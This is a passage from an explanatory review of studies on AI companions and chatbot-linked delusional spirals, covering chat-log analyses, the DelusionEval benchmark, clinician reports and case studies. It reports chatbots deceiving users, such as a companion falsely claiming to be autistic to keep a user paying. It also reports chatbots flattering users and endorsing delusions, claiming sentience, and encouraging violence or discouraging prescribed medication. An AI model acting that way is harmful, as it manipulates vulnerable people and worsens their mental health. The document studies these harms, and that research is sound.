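Most participants thought the relationship had been good for them overall, and some valued behaviours that the researchers criticise. An autistic 20-year-old man had a companion on Kindroid that claimed to be autistic too, with a family that didn't understand it. The claim was false and helped keep him paying, but he felt understood and thought the $40 he spent was worth it. About 20 minutes with his companions could also end a meltdown between therapy sessions. If he is right about the benefit, the deception served both him and the product,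 a case the definition does not cover.

Participants also differed in their views on sexual content. One man chose Kindroid because it could create explicit images, while the women who complained objected to unwanted advances.

Users' satisfaction is not conclusive either. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the chatbot that left them less willing to make amends. The ChatGPT user with the insecure companion stopped taking his anxiety medication and left therapy after the companion helped him manage stress, and he regarded this as a success. Chen and Hiniker point out that patients and therapists should usually make such decisions together. The woman who used Claude, however, took her medication more regularly because her companion encouraged her to.

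During the relationship, the Replika user stopped joining calls with her friends and had to put her phone in a drawer to study. But she credited the companion's pep talks with giving her the confidence to make friends at college. Even the woman who received the suicide threat said the relationship had taught her to avoid possessive partners.

### Sixteen volunteers

The researchers recruited participants on Reddit, Discord and RedNote, a Chinese social network, and directly contacted some people who had posted about their relationships. This may have skewed the sample towards deeply involved users, and stigma may have led participants to leave out what embarrassed them most.

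The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the companions caused the changes participants described. Many were already lonely or had difficult families when they began. One turned to her companion because her human boyfriend wanted to break up.

The diary has its own bias because the researchers asked for difficult conversations and moments of tension, which participants were likely to supply even if they were rare. Participants also chose what to show, as posters on the Replika forum did. Only one shared a complete log, which covered ordinary days as well.

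## Chat logs from 19 people who experienced delusions

Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed chat logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. In 18 of the 19 logs, at least five of the user's messages showed signs of delusional thinking.

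The chatbot was usually ChatGPT, not a companion app. Where the log names the model, 81% of messages come from conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 12% from those with GPT-5. The eight logs that don't name a model contain only about 6% of all messages. Every participant expressed friendship or love for the chatbot, so the logs are still evidence of what can happen when people use a general-purpose chatbot as a companion.

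News reports often call such cases "AI psychosis", but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that this is not a recognised diagnosis. Moore and colleagues instead use "delusional spiral" for a long exchange in which the user and the chatbot build on a false belief together.

### Who donated their logs

Many participants came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel harmed by AI chatbots. Contacts in the media referred others, and some of the 19 had already appeared in widely read news stories. The researchers used software to replace names and other identifying details. Only four participants gave their age and gender. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

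The logs vary widely in size. One person contributed 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, and the two heaviest users together contributed 48%. Five people contributed a single conversation each, the shortest being 125 messages long.

Nine logs contain new pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine contain discussions of AI sentience. Some users believed that they had supernatural powers or that someone was watching them. Several of these conversations started harmlessly. One person asked for career advice and later began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play one of the characters and fell in love after it wrote love letters.

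The study included only people who had experienced delusions, so the logs cannot show how often chatbot use leads to them. It also had no comparison group of people who chatted as much and stayed well, so behaviours that are common in these logs may be equally common in harmless conversations.

### Twenty-eight labels and a score from 0 to 10

The researchers defined 28 labels, which they call codes. Eight cover delusional content; eight cover suicide, self-harm and violence; five cover friendship and romance; five cover sycophancy; and two cover the user's mental health. Each label applies to only one speaker. A user's message counts as delusional thinking, for example, if the user appears to genuinely believe something impossible or extremely implausible. The definition excludes fiction, jokes and widely held beliefs such as astrology and the common religions.

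A model labelled each message using the label's definition, some examples and the three preceding messages. It gave a reason, quoted the relevant words and scored the message from 0 (the behaviour is clearly absent) to 10 (it is unmistakable). A message received the label if its score reached a cutoff, which was 7 for 16 of the labels, including claims of sentience, and 9 for the other 12, including suicidal thoughts. A higher cutoff removes doubtful cases but also misses some real ones.

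To test the annotator, the team took 20 messages for each label, half flagged by the annotator and half picked at random. Three of the researchers judged each of the 560 messages without seeing the annotator's decision. Their agreement with one another was 0.613 on a version of kappa for more than two coders. The annotator's agreement with the majority was 0.566, and it matched the majority on 77.9% of the messages.

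Nearly all of the annotator's errors were false alarms. It missed 8 messages that most raters gave the label, but flagged 116 that most raters rejected. Among the 280 messages picked at random, the annotator flagged 49 and the human majority flagged 25. The published counts may therefore be about twice what people would have found, though ten random messages per label are far too few to correct any single count. GPT-4o made the same kind of error when it labelled the Replika screenshots.

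### Sentience, grandeur and delusion

The table gives the main results. Moore and colleagues report the share for the average participant, which stops the heaviest users from dominating the results. The pooled shares count every message equally and come from totals in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which covers almost the same set of messages. The last column shows how many of the annotator's flags the human majority upheld in the test.

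| Label | Messages | Average participant | All messages pooled | Flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 27,677 | 15.5% | 15.3% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 59,822 | 29.4% | 28.6% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 50,613 | 21.2% | 24.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 75,450 | 37.5% | 36.0% | 4 of 13 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 24,678 | 5.8% | 13.6% | 9 of 12 |
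| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 45,086 | 9.1% | 21.5% | 11 of 12 |

In all but one log, the chatbot repeatedly claimed feelings or consciousness. This is the most solid finding, because messages such as "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul" are easy to classify, and people and the annotator nearly always agreed on them.

The 37.5% figure for grand significance is much less reliable. This label covers claims that the user or their ideas have historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, such as "You birthed the age of conscious emergence." The logs clearly contain such messages, but the human majority upheld fewer than a third of the annotator's flags, so the true share could be well below 37.5%. The raters also hardly agreed among themselves about this label (kappa 0.17), which makes their verdict unreliable too.

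The researchers found sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, but that total includes ordinary encouragement and summaries of what the user had just written, both of which a therapist also offers. They also found "signs of delusions" in more than 45% of all messages, but that category includes mystical or metaphysical themes even when nobody endorses a false belief.

The romance figures more than double when the messages are pooled, because some of the heaviest users had romantic conversations.

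### Romance and long conversations

Moore and colleagues report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was "7.4x more likely" to express it within the next three messages. The 7.4 can't be a ratio of probabilities. By the paper's method, at the pooled rate of 21.5%, the chance that any three chatbot messages include a romantic one is 52%, and 7.4 times that is far more than 100%.

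The 7.4 figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). A probability of 52% corresponds to odds of about 1.07, and multiplying those odds by 7.4 gives 7.9. The chance of a romantic message therefore rose from about 52% to 89%, which is less than double. Similarly, the reported 3.9-fold increase in claims of sentience is a rise from about 56% to 83%.

The rise doesn't show that the user's affection caused the chatbot's romantic replies. Romantic messages cluster in certain conversations, and a chatbot already playing a lover will probably write something romantic whatever the user has just typed. A fairer comparison would be with other moments in the same conversation.

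The other much-quoted result is that messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, preceded conversations that went on more than twice as long. For claims of sentience, the remaining conversation was over 50% longer. The researchers estimated these figures with a regression:

log(messages remaining) = b₀ + b₁ × (label present) + b₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

The equation compares messages at the same relative position in a conversation, such as the halfway point. A message halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100 messages left, and one halfway through a 2,000-message conversation has 1,000. At any given relative position, having more messages left means the whole conversation was longer. The result therefore shows that romantic messages appear in long conversations, but it is not evidence that declarations of love made people stay.

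The researchers acknowledge that romantic themes could either promote heavy use or result from it. People who are attached to a chatbot may both chat longer and write more romantically, and a long conversation allows more time for romance to develop. The farewell experiments provide better evidence on what makes people stay, because they assigned messages at random.

The preprint's results section reports that all 19 users expressed romantic interest, but its discussion puts the number at 15, as does the researchers' summary of the later conference version. The lower figure probably counts only participants who sent at least five messages labelled as romantic interest, since a table in the preprint shows 15 such people. The 19 would then include people with only one to four of these messages, some of which could be mislabelled. The preprint does not confirm this explanation, so 15 is the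 safer figure.

### Suicidal and violent thoughts

Users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves in 69 messages, and violent thoughts about other people in 82. The table shows what the chatbot did within the next three messages. One reply can appear in more than one row.

| Chatbot's response | After 69 suicidal messages | After 82 violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings behind the thought | 47 (66.2%) | 50 (59.6%) |
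| Discouraged the harm | 40 (56.4%) | 14 (16.7%) |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 7 (9.9%) | 28 (33.3%) |

The percentages are the published ones, and the counts are derived from them. The two don't match exactly because the paper's method adds two imaginary cases to each total, which keeps very small samples from producing extreme results. For encouragement of violence, the method divides the 28 real cases by 84 instead of 82, which gives 33.3%.

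The preprint also gives conflicting figures for encouragement of violence, with 17% in the text and 33.3% in a chart caption. The 17% is most likely a slip, because it is the rounded share of cases in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence. The summary of the later conference version gives 33.3% for encouragement, matching the caption, and 16.7% for discouragement.

One of these messages came from a man who believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend. He wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

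Two of the researchers read every message that the annotator had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They upheld 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts (62%). Without this check, the paper would have reported 62% more messages with violent thoughts.

An annotator can be very accurate overall and still be wrong in a large share of its flags for a rare behaviour. The users sent about 181,000 messages, so the 51 false alarms about violence amount to roughly one in every 3,500 non-violent messages. But only about one message in 2,200 was really violent, so the false alarms made up more than a third of the flags. Delusional thinking is hundreds of times more common in these logs, so 51 false flags would have barely changed its count.

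The researchers read only the flagged messages, so they could not find what the annotator had missed, such as a suicidal remark in veiled language. They also didn't check the chatbot's responses by hand in the same way. In the earlier test, the human majority upheld only 3 of 10 flags for encouraging violence, and the same proportion for discouraging it and for encouraging self-harm. Flags that come straight after a violent message are probably more reliable, but the true count could still be well below 28.

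The cases also come from very few people. Only two participants sent five or more of the violent messages, and only three sent five or more of the suicidal ones. The one-third figure therefore describes how a chatbot treated a couple of people in crisis and is not a rate for ChatGPT users in general. Jared Moore, the study's lead author, called these exchanges "edge cases" within the group but "obviously concerning", according to Futurism's *Crunching Numbers*.

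### How a conversation could feed a false belief

*Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposes that a user and a chatbot can strengthen each other's false beliefs in a feedback loop. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. The logs show how this feedback loop might work.

Suppose a man discussing physics with a chatbot asks whether his idea about time is new. The chatbot restates it in technical language and calls it a breakthrough. Reading his own idea in expert-sounding prose feels like confirmation from someone else, so he replies with more confidence. The chatbot generates its next reply from the conversation so far, which now includes his confidence and its own praise, so it is likely to praise the idea again.

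If a chatbot that praises a user also claims to be conscious, the praise seems to come from a mind that understands them. The user can also take its supposed awakening as proof of their own importance, because they believe they caused it. In one log, the chatbot told a user that a ritual message they had pasted into several conversations had built "a symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

Attachment to the chatbot makes a delusion harder to give up. A user who gives it up has to accept that a friend or lover has been misleading them, and may lose the relationship. One participant realised that the chatbot might have lied but refused to abandon it, writing that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

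Relatives might still talk a user out of a delusion, unless the user takes their objections back to the chatbot. One user in the study showed the chatbot articles and acquaintances' accounts that cast doubt on AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

According to The Stanford Daily's *Research Roundup*, Moore told the Stanford Report, a university news service, that chatbots learn in training to frame users' distorted thoughts positively, which "can be destabilizing to a user who is primed for delusion". If so, a reply that is harmless to one person could be dangerous to another.

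### Testing the loop

The logs record each step in this process, but the order of the messages doesn't prove that one step caused the next. Users might have become just as deluded with a less agreeable chatbot. Mehta and colleagues tried to test whether the chatbot contributed by comparing two statistical models of when delusional messages appeared. A model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs far better than one in which the user influenced the chatbot but it didn't influence the user.

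They measured the strength of each influence in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds defined above. They also estimated its half-life, the number of turns it takes for one message's effect to halve.

| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User's delusional messages on the chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot's delusional messages on the user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User's delusional messages on their own later ones | 1.01 | 2.40 |
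| Chatbot's delusional messages on its own later ones | 1.25 | 2.52 |

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on users started weaker but lasted a little longer, and after about two turns it was the stronger of the two. The largest part of the total influence over whole conversations came from the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, and once it had begun to endorse a delusion, it tended to continue.

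Mehta and colleagues point out that this is evidence about timing and doesn't prove cause. A user who is becoming manic might write more and more delusional messages, and the chatbot's replies might only follow that change. The labels could also create some of the pattern. The annotator read each message along with the three before it, so it may have been more likely to label a user's "yes, exactly" as delusional when that came after a wildly delusional reply from the chatbot. An experiment that deliberately fed delusions to people would settle the question but would be unethical.

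*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence she receives. She starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she states one of the two opinions, with a probability proportional to her current confidence in it, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence.

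Each piece of evidence is 1.5 times as likely under the claim it supports as under the other. The user thinks the chatbot picks its evidence impartially, so each reply multiplies or divides her odds on the false claim by 1.5. If twelve more replies support the false claim than the true one, her odds on the false claim grow by a factor of about 130 (1.5¹²), which raises her confidence in it from 50% to over 99%.

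An impartial chatbot almost never makes the simulated user nearly certain of a false claim within 100 rounds. A sycophantic one presents evidence for whatever she has just said, and invents it if necessary. If she voices the false claim early on, the reply makes her more confident in it and so more likely to voice it again. When every reply is sycophantic, half of the 10,000 simulated conversations end with her nearly certain of the false claim. Even when only a tenth of the replies are sycophantic, the rate is significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

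Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly. The simulation shows that a user doesn't have to be ill or stupid to fall into a spiral. However, it doesn't establish whether real people's beliefs follow similar rules, and it leaves out attachment.

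### What a log leaves out

A user may have held a belief before their chat log begins. If they first mention being watched in message 400, they might have got the idea from the chatbot that morning or have held it for years. The logs contain no medical records, and usually no information about what the user was reading, how much they slept or what they told their friends.

Even the record of the chat is incomplete. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, because a user can edit a message or ask for a different reply. Moore and colleagues had to follow one branch and ignore the others. If a user rejected three sober answers before receiving a flattering one, the analysis would show the flattering answer as the first. The team also left out instructions and stored context that can shape a reply without appearing on the user's screen.

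Interviews can supply some of the missing background. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. They had often started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support or ambitious projects with the chatbot. Several came to believe that the chatbot was alive. Some lost sleep or money, contacted outsiders about their discoveries or pursued patents. But the interviewees have since decided that the chatbot misled them, which may affect how they remember the beginning. Clinicians and relatives who knew a user beforehand can sometimes tell more accurately when the user changed.

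The founder of the Human Line Project told Futurism that the findings matched the 350 cases submitted to the group. This is weak confirmation because the group also supplied many of the logs.

### DelusionEval: old conversations, newer models

Most of these logs are conversations with GPT-4o, which, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, OpenAI retired in February 2026. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs to test whether other models behave better.

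They cut conversations from 18 of the participants into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages. For each of 16 chatbot behaviours, they used software to find windows that made sense on their own and in which the behaviour was especially common. Eight researchers then read these windows and kept up to 50 per behaviour. This left 589 different windows, some of which were used for more than one behaviour.

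The tested model receives a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scores the reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question, using the earlier study's definitions and cutoffs. The researchers then discard the reply. For the user's next message, the tested model again receives the original conversation, including the original chatbot's replies.

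The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The newest OpenAI models tested date from March 2026, so the results don't cover later releases. The table shows the percentage of replies with each behaviour for some of the models. Higher is better only in the last column.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Facilitates violence | Discourages self-harm |
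|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 14.6 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 3.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 9.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 0.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 6.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 13.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 4.6 | 37.4 |
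| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 14.9 | 37.4 |

These are not rates for everyday use, because the researchers chose each window for the behaviour it contained. They are useful for comparing models.

Newer models did not always behave better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, though GPT-5.4 almost never did. Google's newer Pro model endorsed delusions much less than its predecessor, but its replies were just as romantic. Grok 4.20, although recent, came close to the original chatbot on several measures and matched it on facilitating violence.

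Larger models weren't reliably safer either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the much smaller Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did so more often than its "mini" version. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no clear difference.

A low sycophancy score can also mean that a model is unresponsive. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had the lowest score of all but discouraged self-harm in fewer than 6% of its replies. The test also counts some kindness as sycophancy. When a user announced 30 days of sobriety, GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller version of GPT-5.4, congratulated them, and the judge gave the reply 10 out of 10 for "positive affirmation".

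### What the replay can and cannot measure

Comparing today's models with the original chatbot exaggerates the progress. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, which averaged 86.2% across the four delusion-related behaviours, but it averaged 50.3% when the researchers ran it again on the same windows. Much of this gap arises because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, and the team picked windows in which the original replies had been especially bad. The missing memory and hidden instructions may also explain some of it.

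The rerun of GPT-4o is therefore the better baseline. GPT-5.4's average of 15.6% is an improvement of about 35 percentage points over the rerun, half the improvement suggested by the original logs. The improvement is still large, and it held up when the researchers left out each participant in turn.

Twenty messages is short for a delusional spiral, and some conversations in the logs ran to thousands. In a separate analysis, the team gave GPT-5.4 more of the preceding conversation. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each additional 100 messages also raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and romantic or friendly attachment by about 6. Only long conversations had that many extra messages, so the comparison partly reflects which conversations were long enough to include. But the finding fits the many-turn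 simulations of companion characters, in which problems often appeared only after several replies.

The test could also make a model look worse than it is. The tested model starts with up to about nine replies from another chatbot, presented as its own, so a model that would have challenged the user at the outset cannot do so. No version of the test shows how a user would have reacted to a better answer, because the next message in the transcript always responds to the original answer.

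The researchers also did not test the apps that people use. They reached the models through programming interfaces, which lack the apps' memory and standing instructions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit comparing these interfaces with the chat apps, notes that researchers almost never test the apps. DelusionEval also included no companion apps, which add a character to the memory and instructions.

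GPT-5.1, the judge, had a kappa of 0.51 for these 16 behaviours on messages that people had labelled for the earlier study, slightly below that of a Google model. OpenAI made GPT-5.1 as well as the newest models that scored best, and both OpenAI and Google helped to fund the work. Using a second judge from another company would be an easy check. However, favouritism towards OpenAI is unlikely to explain the large difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, since OpenAI made both.

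One reply from a large Qwen model suggests why some newer models still fail. A user told her AI companion that she wanted to travel the world telling people how it had come into being. Qwen's written reasoning included a caution against claiming to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but went on to treat the exchange as a roleplay in which the model could be "alive" through her love. The user saw only the model's answer, which was that this was the mission it was born for.

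## Reports from users, relatives and clinicians about delusions

Relatives and clinicians can supply some of the history missing from the chat logs. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 written accounts from affected users and people close to them. Two other teams searched the notes of large psychiatric services for patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. Most of the chatbots named in these sources are general-purpose, chiefly ChatGPT.

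### Where the 185 reports came from

People submitted these accounts between August 2025 and February 2026 through a form on the website of the Human Line Project, a support group. The group also supplied many of the donated chat logs, so some people may appear in both studies. Of 237 responses, the researchers excluded 52 that were duplicates, empty or lacking in detail. That left 95 first-hand accounts from users and 90 second-hand accounts, mostly from close relatives (40) and partners (27).

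Two clinicians read each account and marked each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third settled disagreements. The published figures count only features marked "present", so they don't distinguish between a relative who forgot to mention sleep and one who wrote that the person slept well.

The clinicians found delusions in 102 accounts (55.1%). They agreed only moderately on this (kappa 0.52), probably because it is seldom clear from a short account how firmly someone held a belief. Of the 102 people, 58 had grandiose beliefs, such as having a world-changing mission, 35 had persecutory beliefs, and 47 believed the AI was conscious.

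In 50 of the 102 accounts, the writer described the chatbot validating the beliefs. Only 3 of all 185 accounts clearly described a chatbot challenging them, but that figure means little because users whom a chatbot had talked out of a delusion would have no harm to report.

Isolation was the most common consequence (105 accounts), followed by relationship breakdown (61), hospital admission (39) and job loss (31). Four second-hand accounts described a suicide. Nobody verified the accounts, and everyone who filled in the form already believed a chatbot had done harm. Morrin and colleagues therefore present the figures as an early warning, not an estimate of how common such harm is.

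### Why users and relatives tell different stories

| Feature | First-hand accounts (95) | Second-hand accounts (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Belief in AI consciousness | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |

The simplest explanation for the gap is loss of insight, which means that a person no longer recognises their beliefs or behaviour as signs of illness. A man who is certain he has woken a conscious machine thinks he has made a discovery, so he has no reason to fill in a form for people harmed by chatbots, but his wife does. Users who do write in have often regained some distance from what happened, and all eight accounts that described a recovery were first-hand.

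Morrin and colleagues also suggest that relatives may report more severe cases. This fits the finding that symptoms were ongoing in 26.7% of second-hand accounts and 6.3% of first-hand ones. But the two groups hardly differ on hospital admission, or on admission against the patient's will (8.4% and 8.9%). If severity were the main reason for the gap of 38 percentage points in loss of insight, the groups should differ on admissions too.

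The form may have widened some gaps, because it included direct questions to relatives about whether the person had said the AI was "conscious, alive, or a real person" and whether the person had withdrawn from others. Direct questions bring out details that a writer might otherwise leave out, so the figures for AI consciousness and isolation are less comparable than the figure for insight, for which the relatives' form had no specific question.

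The two groups also described different kinds of people. Users who wrote about themselves had a median age of 30, compared with 38 for users described by others, and 12 of the 13 minors were in the first-hand group. A teenager who can't stop chatting may report it himself, while his parents may not know. Asking a user and a relative about the same episode would show how much of the gap depends on who describes it, but the study doesn't report any such pairs.

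The study's overall figure for previous psychiatric diagnoses, 32.4% of cases, is misleading because the relatives' form didn't ask about diagnoses. Among users writing about themselves, 54.7% reported a previous diagnosis, though only 8.4% had a diagnosed psychotic disorder.

### Searching ten million case notes

Psychiatric records avoid one problem with the web form, because clinicians wrote them for treatment, not to report a chatbot. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. The records held more than ten million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 (Petrova 2026, *AI and mental health*).

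The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read them and agreed that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 of the 38. In six, the chatbot seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts or the patient had asked it about ways to self-harm. Five had eating disorders and had used a chatbot to fixate on calories. The notes also described 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

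The 38 patients are about 0.07% of those whose records the team searched, but this figure doesn't measure how often chatbots harm patients. Clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so a case was counted only if the patient mentioned one and someone wrote it down. The search would also have missed a note that mentioned only "Replika". Østergaard calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, and thinks that growing awareness among staff explains part of the rise in such notes over time. The count could also be too high, because the clinicians could not know whether a patient would have got worse anyway.

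Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, but added a comparison. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, they found 73 with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. They judged that a chatbot had worsened psychosis in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and the remaining 17 had used chatbots for ordinary things such as finding recipes.

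Of the 28 patients in the first group, 17 (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 8 of the 28 who only had delusions about AI and 3 of the 17 ordinary users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Alternatively, doctors may take a fuller history from someone who has never been psychotic before, and so hear more about chatbots. Most of these patients were not new to psychiatry. The records of 25 of the 28 show psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode had taken some at some point.

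The researchers write that their rate of 0.013% (28 in 215,712) "converges" with OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI's figure is about five times as high and includes signs of illness whatever their cause.

### How many cases involve companion apps

In the 185 accounts, 126 people had used ChatGPT, 15 had used Character.AI and one had used Replika. Character.AI and Replika, the two companion apps, therefore account for at most 8.6% of the cases. The share for all companion apps could be somewhat higher, since the study doesn't give separate figures for others, such as JanitorAI, which was an option on the form. It also doesn't report how many of the people with delusions had used a companion app.

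Among users who wrote about themselves, at most 14.7% had used one of the two apps, but 31.6% said they had used a chatbot for companionship. Most of those who used one for companionship must therefore have used general-purpose chatbots.

The share is unknown for the hospital studies. The Danish search terms were skewed towards ChatGPT, and the notes at Vanderbilt mentioned ChatGPT in 15 of the 28 cases.

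Companion apps' low share of the cases doesn't show that they are safer. ChatGPT has far more users, so it would account for most cases even if the risk to each user were the same.

### One patient, two episodes

A single case can show the order of events in more detail than a survey. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) draws on the chat logs and medical history of "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional. She took an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant, and had never been psychotic or manic.

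A woman began using GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she asked whether he had left an AI version of himself for her to find. The chatbot warned that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She kept pressing it through another sleepless night. It listed traces he had left online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and eventually assured her, "You're not crazy."

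Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant and gave her antipsychotic medication. Her delusions went away, and she left after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then took her off the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, following a flight and another stretch of poor sleep, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital for three days.

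Lost sleep and the stimulant preceded both episodes, but the chatbot encouraged the delusion mainly in the first. Pierre and colleagues accept that the second episode is evidence against the chatbot as a cause, but they still conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped the first delusion to form. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist not involved in the case, says in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot is unlikely to have been the only cause. The second episode is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a belief that a chatbot helped to build in spring could return on its own in summer.

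### Trigger, amplifier or theme

The three main accounts of the chatbot's role in such cases differ on what would have happened without it. If the chatbot triggered the illness, the person would otherwise have stayed well. If it worsened an existing or emerging illness, the person would still have been ill, but less severely or later. If it only supplied the theme of the delusion, the person would have been just as ill but believed something else.

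Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. The cases that best fit this warning are first episodes that follow weeks of heavy use. The clinicians marked 44.9% of the 185 accounts as a suspected first mental illness, but their agreement on that judgement was limited (kappa = 0.35), and many of those accounts came from relatives who had not been asked about earlier diagnoses. The Vanderbilt raters judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three of their 28 cases.

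They classified 18 of the 28 as amplification, which is also how Østergaard explains the Danish cases. He argues that sycophancy helps consolidate a delusion that already exists or is developing. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who fits this account well, because doctors had diagnosed his psychosis before he began spending most evenings with an AI.

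The clearest evidence of amplification comes from a case in Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. A man in his thirties became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine, and slept about five hours over six nights. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were a more likely cause of his illness than the chatbot. But in the transcript, ChatGPT told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that a hospital had just prescribed. He refused the drug and cited the chatbot's advice, so the chatbot seems to have interfered with his treatment even if it didn't cause his illness.

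The third account has historical precedent. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients have long believed that radios and televisions were sending them messages, and it treats chatbots as the latest such technology. The Vanderbilt notes support this account, since as many patients had delusions about AI with no documented chatbot use as had been made worse by a chatbot. The comparison is limited because a chatbot, unlike a television, replies to the user. In the transcripts from Ms. A and the man in his thirties, and in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots added details and reassurance that the users had not supplied. The commentary accepts that this responsiveness is new.

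Heavy chatbot use may also be a symptom. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported Ms. A's case, compares it to the many showers a patient with bipolar disorder takes when manic, which are an early sign of the mania but don't cause it. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says that nobody knows for sure.

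More than one of these accounts can be true of the same person. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months before she became manic. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a family history of mood disorder and a probable viral infection, and she regularly drank energy drinks. Doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder. She might well have become ill at some point without the chatbot, but it could still have affected when she became ill and what she believed.

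### Objections to the term "AI psychosis"

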